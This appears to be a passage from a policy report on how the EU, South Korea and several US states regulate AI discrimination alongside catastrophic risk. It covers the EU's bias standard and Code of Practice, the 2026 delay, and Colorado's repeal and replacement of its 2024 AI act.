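The draft standard for bias, prEN 18283, went out for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano reports that it acknowledges that a system cannot do best on every fairness measure at once, and that it leaves the choice of measure to the provider. The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in the non-discrimination article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it then selects a measure, justifies it, and decides before testing how much error it will tolerate. The provider records all this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

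The draft also requires evidence that the system is acceptable, not just a failure to find bias. Say the software company decides that the shares of older and younger applicants its tool recommends may differ by at most ten percentage points. It tests the tool on 50 people from each age group, and the tool recommends half of each. An ordinary test for bias would find none. But with so few people, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 20 points, so the company would fail because it has not shown that the difference is below ten. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about four points, and the same result would be enough to pass.

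Providers must test the data and the system's output, but the draft merely recommends testing real-world outcomes. For the supermarket, the output is the ranking of applicants and the outcome is who gets the job. Nobody would have to check whether a balanced ranking still led to unbalanced hiring, which could happen if managers trusted the ranking more for some applicants than for others.

Napolitano's main criticism is that the company chooses what "fair" means and the people affected never learn what it chose, because it shares the bias profile only with the authorities. She compares this with Facebook's job adverts. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France, Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although neither targeted a gender. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found discrimination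 in 2025, but they acted only because an outside group had investigated. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision and argued that its system reaches the people most interested in each advert.

DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's official summary of the draft, gives this criticism some support. It says the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A provider still could not easily leave out sex or ethnic origin, since the draft starts from the Charter's list, and it could not change its measure after seeing the results. The tolerance is a bigger worry, because a lenient company could allow a 20-point gap, write a plausible justification and approve its own work. Following the standard would not protect the company from a discrimination claim, but the applicant would first have to suspect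 that something was wrong.

Critics also object to how the standards were developed. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS lists bias among the topics of these drafts and reports complaints that using a smaller group weakens the principle of consensus. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* put that complaint to the Commission's president, and its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in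 late November 2026. The process matters because the experts are deciding how far companies may choose their own definition of fair treatment.

### The 2026 delay

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

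According to the regulation, compliance was more expensive than expected because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were set up slowly. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that the first standard, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, more than two months after the original start date.

The timetable for general-purpose models did not change, and their rules have applied since August 2025. Developers can follow a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity but did not depend on the standards bodies. The EU's rules on the most dangerous models therefore went ahead while those on hiring were delayed. The delayed rules all depend on technical standards. A simple preference for safety over rights would not explain the delays, because the rules on AI in physical products are delayed even longer than those on hiring tools.

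In November 2025, the Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules once standards and other support were ready, and no later than the two new dates. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates. The regulation adopts the Commission's view that the changes make the Act workable "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and rights.

EDRi calls the law a rollback. It argues that the Commission should have given authorities more money and companies earlier guidance instead of reopening rules that had never applied. It also warns that the delay encourages companies to sell their systems early. If the software company first sells its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers indefinitely, and the high-risk rules will apply only if it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August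 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The Commission has a good case on the content of the rules, since the duties on a hiring tool's provider are nearly the same as before. The critics have the stronger case on timing. The high-risk rules may not protect an applicant rejected by an old tool in 2029, though discrimination and data protection law still apply. There may also be another delay. The bias draft was not due out for comment until October, so a final version by the end of 2026 looks unlikely.

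Parliament and Council also amended the Act to move machinery out of its main regime and into the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. EDRi objects that machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in a warehouse machine can also monitor workers and set their pace. The regulation calls for protection "consistent with" the AI Act but describes the additions as "health and safety requirements", so it is unclear how much protection workers' other rights will keep.

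Other parts of the amendments bring the supervision of safety and rights closer together. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, also becomes the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model. If the developer of a large model used it to build and sell a hiring tool, one office would enforce the rules for both the model and the tool.

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, if the provider intends this use or fails to take reasonable precautions against it. The regulation's suggested precautions include training a model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Developers use much the same methods to keep models from helping with weapons, so here techniques familiar from safety work protect an individual's dignity.

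### Sensitive data and the search for bias

To find out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, someone has to know which applicants belong to that minority. EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing information in "special categories", which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not special categories, so the software company could check for age bias under the ordinary privacy rules, but it needs special permission to check for bias against disabled applicants.

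The original Act gave that permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to their deployers and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The permission applies only if the data are strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The company must restrict access, keep the data secure, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias, if not sooner.

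The wider permission in Article 4a removes a legal excuse for not testing for bias, but it creates no obligation to test. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias under Article 10, but only from December 2027. The supermarket may test its own shortlists for ethnic bias, but the Act never requires it to. It also has a reason not to, since an applicant could use any disparity it finds as evidence in court.

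One of the conditions bars the company from transmitting the data to other parties or giving them access to it. Read literally, this would stop the supermarket from passing applicants' ethnic data to the software company, which is the one that can fix the tool. It might also keep the data from an independent auditor.

EDRi thinks the permission goes too far. It warns that companies will start to treat using sensitive data as a normal part of AI development, and that AI tools can now re-identify people in data stripped of names. The risk is greatest outside the high-risk category, where authorities have less oversight. These are real dangers, but without any such data an ethnic disparity can go undetected, so the people it harms have competing interests in privacy and equality. Article 4a is a reasonable compromise for a company that already wants to find bias. Evaluators who test whether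 a model can help build a weapon seldom face this conflict, because they don't need to know anyone's religion or medical history.

### South Korea's single statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also covers both concerns. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring and loan screening, must plan how to manage risks, explain results and protect users, and must have people supervise the system. A separate article requires companies whose systems were trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. As in the EU, the law mostly sets separate duties for the two concerns, but in Korea the same ministry, for science and information technology, oversees both.

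Korea's duties are lighter than the EU's. Companies need only make an effort to assess the effects of high-impact AI on fundamental rights, though public bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed. Korea brought its rules for hiring tools and powerful models into force on the same day, without waiting for detailed standards, but a company that ignores them currently risks very little. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The EU's maximum for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

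## Does discrimination count as a systemic risk of the most capable models?

The AI Act's rules for hiring tools grew out of product safety. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act instead requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission between late 2024 and July 2025. The experts borrowed heavily from safety frameworks that companies had written with weapons and cyberattacks in mind. Their early drafts also required developers to assess discrimination, but they later dropped this requirement. The dispute that followed concerned both what the Act means and whether a procedure designed for catastrophes can deal with unfair treatment.

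### The words "specific to"

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk in three parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
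- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for example through companies that build products on the model.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced" models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

Discrimination violates a fundamental right, so the definition clearly covers its subject matter. The difficulty is that much simpler software can discriminate too. *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory introduction, points towards including discrimination. It mentions "discriminatory content", lists "model fairness" among the influences on systemic risk, and describes the risk as growing with both capabilities and reach. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera,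 Caroli and Harris, 2025) says that legislators took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI that covers harmful bias. But courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles and cannot use them to override those articles.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) considers three readings of "specific to". In the first, a risk is a whole category, such as bioterrorism or discrimination, and hardly any risk qualifies because older models can contribute to most of them. In the second, a risk is a level of danger, and it qualifies when the most advanced models make it significantly greater than other models do. The third and broadest reading requires only that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, even if older ones share it, so ordinary text generation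 and the bias that comes with it would count. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule but conclude that the second reading prevails, because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power.

This comparison is fairly easy for weapons, since a newer model can give an attacker much more help than an older one. For discrimination, the answer depends on whether one measures the share of decisions that are unfair or the total number of unfair decisions. Suppose companies use an old model for a million decisions a year, and 4% of them, or 40,000, are unfair. Its successor's rate is only 2%, but it is so useful that companies use it for ten million decisions a year. The number of unfair decisions then rises to 200,000, even though the rate has halved.

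Recital 110 supports counting the total, because it mentions reach. Article 3(65) also mentions reach, but only in the part about market impact. So it is unclear whether a model's popularity can make a risk specific to its capabilities, especially since a cheap older model may have more users than the most advanced one.

The evidence on bias rates doesn't settle the question either. In a longer draft of the same paper, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) report that further training can reduce explicit bias, possibly more so in larger models. However, one study found that implicit bias increased with size in the Llama and GPT families. They call the findings mixed but still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, mainly because companies use the most advanced models widely and people trust them more. Their conclusion is plausible if these models are widely used because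 they are more capable, but a developer could reasonably dispute that.

### Four versions of the list

The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice included large-scale discrimination among its systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024 and the second to 19 December.

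Discrimination came last on the list, which annoyed digital-rights campaigners. CDT Europe's *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) objected to the condition that discrimination be "large-scale", because companies might neglect small minorities. It also objected to the word "illegal", since no other listed risk had to be illegal. CDT Europe wanted better-evidenced harms to come first and saw little evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger from weapons. That argument is much weaker now that Anthropic has judged that its own model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon.

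The experts kept the disputed wording in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as one of five risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic. They were concerned about models used in many high-stakes decisions, and about products that inherit discriminatory patterns from the models they are built on. The entry covered discrimination arising from a model's own tendencies, not from deliberate misuse.

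The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, presented in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of optional risks, along with threats to privacy and democratic processes and the generation of child sexual abuse material. Within weeks, the Act's lead negotiators protested in a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, and civil-society groups sent a letter of their own.

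| Version | Where discrimination stood | What a signatory had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Last on the main list | Treat it as a systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | On a compulsory list of five | Treat it as a systemic risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On an optional list | Consider it, and select it only if specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final text, July 2025 | Among the examples of risks to consider | Consider it, and assess it fully only if it meets the legal definition |

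### What developers must consider

The final text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, no longer has an optional list. Each signatory first lists the risks its model could pose, based on the five types of harm in Article 3(65). Appendix 1.1 of the Code gives non-discrimination as one of the examples that signatories "will draw upon". The signatory then analyses where each risk comes from, and Appendix 1.3 lists "discriminatory bias" as a possible source. Finally, the signatory decides which risks are systemic. The Code treats the "specific to" test as essential to this decision, so a signatory that believes its model is no more biased than older ones can drop discrimination. Each signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report that describes how it identified risks.

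Four risks do not go through this filter, and every signatory must assess them:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The entry on manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. It could therefore cover a campaign that used a model to target a religious minority with tailored lies, but it would not cover a biased ranking of job applicants.

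In *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, welcomes the end of the optional list and concludes that fundamental rights are now part of the assessment. Hacker and colleagues still see a gap and doubt that companies or the AI Office will look far beyond the four compulsory risks. They are probably right, because the test for whether a company must assess discrimination has not changed since the third draft.

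### What follows from being on the list

When a company identifies a systemic risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. Before release, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is too high, the company must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add protections, and assess it again. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

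All of this would apply to discrimination if a company identified it as a systemic risk. If the company decides it isn't one, these rules don't require the company to test for bias, and outside evaluators have no duty to look for risks it left out.

The compulsory list also determines how companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four listed risks, they must define measurable "tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company might set one tier for models that can help a novice make a known weapon and a higher tier for models that can help an expert design a new weapon.

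Such tiers are hard to write for discrimination, because it is a tendency rather than a skill. An evaluator could give a model pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name and measure how often it prefers one group. But the result would not measure the model's capabilities, and a more capable model might well discriminate less. The Code allows "other appropriate" criteria for risks outside the list if tiers are unsuitable, and a maximum gap between groups could be one of these. Returning discrimination to the final list would therefore require companies to invent an unsuitable scale of capabilities. The second draft allowed tiers based on harmful scenarios or expected harm, which would have worked better.

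The assessment procedure could cover fairness with little change, but the capability thresholds could not. The company would still set its own limits, and ALLAI opposes this for every systemic risk.

If a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, a signatory must report it as a serious incident within 15 days of learning of the model's role. A company might therefore still have to report discrimination that it was never required to test for.

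### The case for a short list

The chairs defended their reading in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the Code. They say the legal definition centres on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. They also asked the Commission to declare that the duties cover only these risks. Their reading of Article 3(65) is the more natural one, and it lets a small AI Office concentrate on dangers that few other authorities have the expertise to examine.

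One practical argument for leaving the companies that use a model to deal with bias is that its developer cannot foresee every job, customer and setting.

The drafters also argued that other laws were better suited to the risks they had made optional. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes them as citing the AI Act's rules for AI systems, data protection law, and two laws on large digital platforms. This argument matters most for the people affected, because removing a duty from the Code does them little harm if another law already imposes it.

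Another motive was to ease compliance by following safety frameworks that companies already used. *Civil society's urgent warning*, the open letter to Virkkunen, replies that many of these frameworks, including those of Google and Meta, leave out bias and discrimination. Copying them would therefore turn the companies' own choice into the official way of complying with EU law.

### The case against it

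The Act's negotiators said they had never intended such a narrow list. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues explain that, for the negotiators, a risk can be systemic because many people adopt a model, even if the risk does not come from the model's advanced capabilities. On this view, the computing threshold and similar criteria determine which models the rules cover, and the developer of a covered model must then address all its serious risks.

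The negotiators' reading makes sense as policy but fits the text poorly. The words "specific to" are part of the definition of systemic risk, and this reading makes them nearly redundant. Legislators' later statements about their intentions cannot change the words they adopted. CDT avoids this problem by arguing that some bias grows with capability. It cites research that found more prejudice against speakers of African American English in larger models.

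The critics' practical case is stronger. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. The third draft required developers to document how they looked for bias in their data, but CDT found that they did not have to share this with the companies building on their models. Those companies can still test their own products, hide applicants' names or switch to another model. But these measures may miss bias triggered by a person's writing style or address, and every company has to repeat the work, whereas a developer could correct the model once for all of them.

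Widespread use of one model can also change the nature of the harm. If employers use different biased tools, an applicant who does badly with one may do well with another, but if the tools share a model, the same bias can disadvantage the applicant at every employer. Hacker and colleagues count this as a systemic risk in the ordinary sense, because a fault in one component affects hiring, lending and other fields at the same time. Mobley's complaint is similar, although it concerns one company's hiring software.

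### Do other laws fill the gap?

Suppose a letting agency receives 300 email enquiries about a flat. An assistant built on one of the most advanced models summarises the emails and puts the most promising at the top, and an employee then invites 20 people to view the flat. The model tends to describe people with foreign names as less reliable, so the employee invites few of them.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not sorting enquiries about private flats, so nobody has to check the assistant's data for bias or assess its effect on rights unless it assesses creditworthiness. The Digital Services Act requires a risk assessment only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to a few very large "gatekeeper" companies and, as CDT notes, contains no duty to assess fundamental rights.

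Data protection law is more useful. The agency must handle enquirers' data fairly, and may have to carry out an impact assessment if its use of the data is likely to put their rights at high risk. But these duties fall on the agency, which cannot see how the developer trained the model. CDT adds that regulators are still working out how data protection law applies to models themselves.

EU discrimination law forbids ethnic discrimination in housing offered to the public, though the drafters did not name that law in the passage CDT quotes. The agency would be breaking the law even if it did not know the model was biased. (For age, religion and disability, EU discrimination law mostly covers work, so a person looking for a flat would depend on national law.) But an enquirer who hears nothing back has little reason to suspect discrimination, and any claim would normally be against the agency.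 The developer could keep supplying the same model to a thousand other agencies.

The drafters were therefore right that other laws forbid much of this discrimination, but those laws do not require the developer to look for it before release. If the assistant ranked job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027, though CDT doubts that they would cover bias in the underlying model. Article 9 requires the provider of a hiring tool to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or through technical information. CDT's doubt is slightly overstated, because choosing a less biased model is a design decision, but a provider can choose only among the models available.

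The Digital Services Act suggests a way to resolve the dispute over specificity. It explicitly lists discrimination among the systemic risks that very large platforms must assess, and it selects those platforms by their number of users, regardless of how advanced their technology is. Hacker and colleagues propose a similar separation for the AI Act. The law would define systemic risk by the harm and state separately which developers must assess it, using thresholds such as computing power or company size. A legislature could then add discrimination to the list of systemic risks without placing the full set of duties on every small developer. The change would also fix an oddity in the current rules, under which an older model can stop counting as one of "the most advanced" when a better one appears, even if it has the same faults and as many users as before.

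### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. When ALLAI reviewed the Code in 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it, and Meta had refused.

The Code makes it hard for outsiders to check what these companies do about discrimination. Signatories give the AI Office their full reports but need to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises this limit for reducing public scrutiny. A company could conclude that discrimination is not specific to its model, explain this to the AI Office, and never tell the public. Published bias scores would not reveal that conclusion, since a developer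 can run a bias benchmark, as Anthropic does, without treating discrimination as a systemic risk or setting a limit that would stop a release.

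## How did US states come to use separate laws for discrimination and catastrophe?

The EU's AI Act covers both discrimination and catastrophic risk, though in different chapters. American states have mostly written separate laws for the two. California, New York and Illinois have laws on catastrophic risk from the most capable models. Those states and Colorado have other rules for software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Colorado came closest to using one method for both concerns. In 2024 it applied duties typical of safety law to discrimination, but it repealed them two years later, before any company had to comply.

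### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as the use of AI that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" because of age, race, disability or another protected characteristic. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, and a company meets it by taking the precautions a sensible company would take, even if harm still occurs.

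Colorado's act listed many of those precautions. A deployer, such as a lender, needed a risk management programme that was reasonable for its size and took account of NIST's framework or a similar one. It had to write an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose and data, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the deployer had done about that risk. The deployer also had to check each system annually for actual discrimination and report any it found to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Developers had to explain to their customers how they had tested for bias.

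If the attorney general sued, the court would presume that a company following these rules had used reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. A company also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to expose its faults, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. Frontier developers use red teaming to learn whether a model will help with weapons or cyberattacks. A Colorado lender would have used much the same method to look for bias.

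### Why Colorado repealed it

Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the Colorado AI Act, and he soon set up a group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Businesses called the act burdensome. Legislators could agree only to postpone its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

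On 9 April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. Its main arguments were that the act was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado, violated free speech, and denied people equal protection of the law (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). On free speech, xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). This argument applies better to a chatbot than to a credit score, which is little more than an estimate.

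The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case later that month and focused on equal protection. It objected to the duty to prevent unintentional "disparate impact", which European law calls indirect discrimination. The department feared that a company told to avoid gaps between groups might start adjusting its results by race or sex. It also objected to the act's exception for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

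Colorado had reasonable answers to both points. The definition covered only "unlawful" impact, so the act did not forbid any outcome that other laws allowed, and the exception applied to widening a pool of applicants, not to choosing among them. But these answers would not have satisfied an administration that opposes disparate-impact liability itself, and the legislature repealed the act before the court decided the question.

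The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI in asking the court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed. Its order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and lasts until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Legislators then moved quickly on a new bill, which Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026) shows under deliberation on 1 May, passed on 12 May and signed on 14 May.

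The lawsuit probably affected the timing more than the decision to change the law, since Polis had asked for amendments two years earlier. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions wider pressures, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's own delay. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 act and its replacement, but the replacement had broader support. The House passed the 2024 act by 41 votes to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whereas both chambers passed the replacement by overwhelming majorities.

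### What the new act keeps and drops

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision made on or after 1 January 2027. It replaces most duties to look for discrimination with rights for the person affected.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
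| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required of most deployers | Dropped |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination found | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Notice before the decision | A statement about the system and the decision | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After a refusal | The principal reasons and the system's contribution | A description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
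| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, as far as commercially reasonable |

Lawyers disagree about whether the new act is narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine calls its scope significantly narrower. Goodwin thinks it may apply to tools with less influence on a decision than the old act required, and notes that it removes an exemption for banks. Both are partly right, because companies have fewer duties under the new act, but some that could have avoided the old one must now comply.

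Much depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January. For example, the attorney general may clarify when a software output has more than a trivial influence on a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year to comply after the final rules are published. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

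### A rejected loan applicant under both acts

Suppose Elena asks an online lender in Denver for $15,000 to buy a car. The lender scores her application with a model it bought from a software company, and refuses the loan because her score is low. Her file may contain someone else's unpaid phone bill. Or the file may be accurate, but the model gives lower scores to everyone from certain neighbourhoods, most of whose residents are Latino.

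Under the 2024 act, the lender would have told Elena beforehand that it used a high-risk AI system and what the system was for. After refusing her, it would have given its principal reasons, explained how much the system contributed to the decision, and named the types and sources of data. She could then have corrected the phone bill and appealed, with human review if technically feasible. She probably would not have discovered the neighbourhood effect. But unless the lender qualified for a small-business exemption, it would have had to look for such patterns every year.

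From January 2027, the first notice can be a link on the lender's application page. Within 30 days of the refusal, the lender must describe the decision and the model's role in plain language. It must also tell Elena how to find out which model it used and what kinds of data went into that model. She can still have the phone bill corrected and ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the decision, and consider the primary evidence rather than simply defer to the score.

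The new act may serve Elena slightly better on the phone bill, because it sets a deadline and defines what a meaningful review involves. It does much less about the neighbourhoods, because her data are accurate and the act gives her no right to correct the score itself. A reviewer looking at one file also cannot see a pattern across thousands, and the act does not require the lender to look for one.

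Elena would still learn the reasons for the refusal, because the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give them. The lender may send one notice that satisfies both laws. A rejected job applicant generally has no similar federal right, so losing the "principal reasons" rule matters more in hiring than in lending.

If Elena suspected discrimination, she could sue under existing law but not under the new act. The act divides responsibility between the lender and the software company according to their fault, and prevents either from using a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Goodwin expects this to encourage the testing that the legislature stopped requiring. It may do so where a lawsuit is likely, but Elena knows only about her own refusal and would need figures on other applicants to show a pattern.

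Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review rules. Until 2030, a company usually has 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, if correction is possible. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the court order on enforcement was still in place in October.

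### The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties fall on the few developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

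- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that includes how the developer protects the model from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and any work by outside evaluators. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send the office summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law doesn't set a level of danger at which the developer must stop.

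*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies have most of the expertise, so under this design the state lets them choose their precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check it. Officials can use that evidence to write better rules later.

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators later brought its terms close to California's. Illinois went further and required a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026).

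California's definition leaves out ordinary discrimination, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 without testing for bias. Both versions of New York's definition left it out too. Suppose 1,000 lenders use the same model, and its bias leads them to refuse loans to 200,000 people. Nobody has died, and a refused loan isn't damage to property. The harm comes from many separate decisions instead of a single incident, and the model hasn't helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control.

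Colorado's new act might not reach that developer either. It excludes chatbots and similar technology if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit using them that way. It also exempts a company that supplies a component if someone else builds the component into a decision tool without the company's knowledge. If a lender uses a general-purpose model against the developer's terms, the lender remains responsible for the decision, but the developer may have no duty under either kind of law to examine how the model treats different groups.

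### California's rules on automated decisions

California regulates unfair decisions through two agencies that have no part in SB 53. One of them, the California Privacy Protection Agency, has rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's act. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, while Colorado's act covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

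California's rules also apply only if the software replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a system if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Workday's argument that recruiters decide whom to reject could therefore matter a great deal under these rules. It would matter less in Colorado, where a ranking that affects the outcome is covered even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

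California's rules give the people they do cover more protection than Colorado's. The business must explain beforehand how the system works and must usually let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. One exception covers tools that only assess a job applicant's ability, but the tool must work and not discriminate unlawfully, so employers who want the exception have a reason to test for bias. The same privacy regulations require businesses to assess the risks of using such technology for significant decisions.

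California's Civil Rights Council has had rules on automated hiring since October 2025. They apply existing employment discrimination law to software and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. A company's bias testing, or its failure to test, can count as evidence in a discrimination case. The rules also treat a firm that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, and whether such a firm is an agent is the central question in Mobley's case.

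Illinois also has separate laws for catastrophe and discrimination. Its frontier AI law covers the first, and an amendment to its Human Rights Act prohibits employers from using AI in ways that cause illegal discrimination. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023.

### Federal action on both fronts

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order did not change the statutes behind those rules, so private claimants such as Mobley can still sue under them. But rejected applicants can expect less help from federal agencies.

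Another order, in July 2025, addressed a different kind of bias. It directed agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it described diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. The government was using its buying power to influence the model itself. The order covers a model's answers to users, such as its account of a historical event, but does not cover whether a tool built on the model ranks equally qualified applicants equally.

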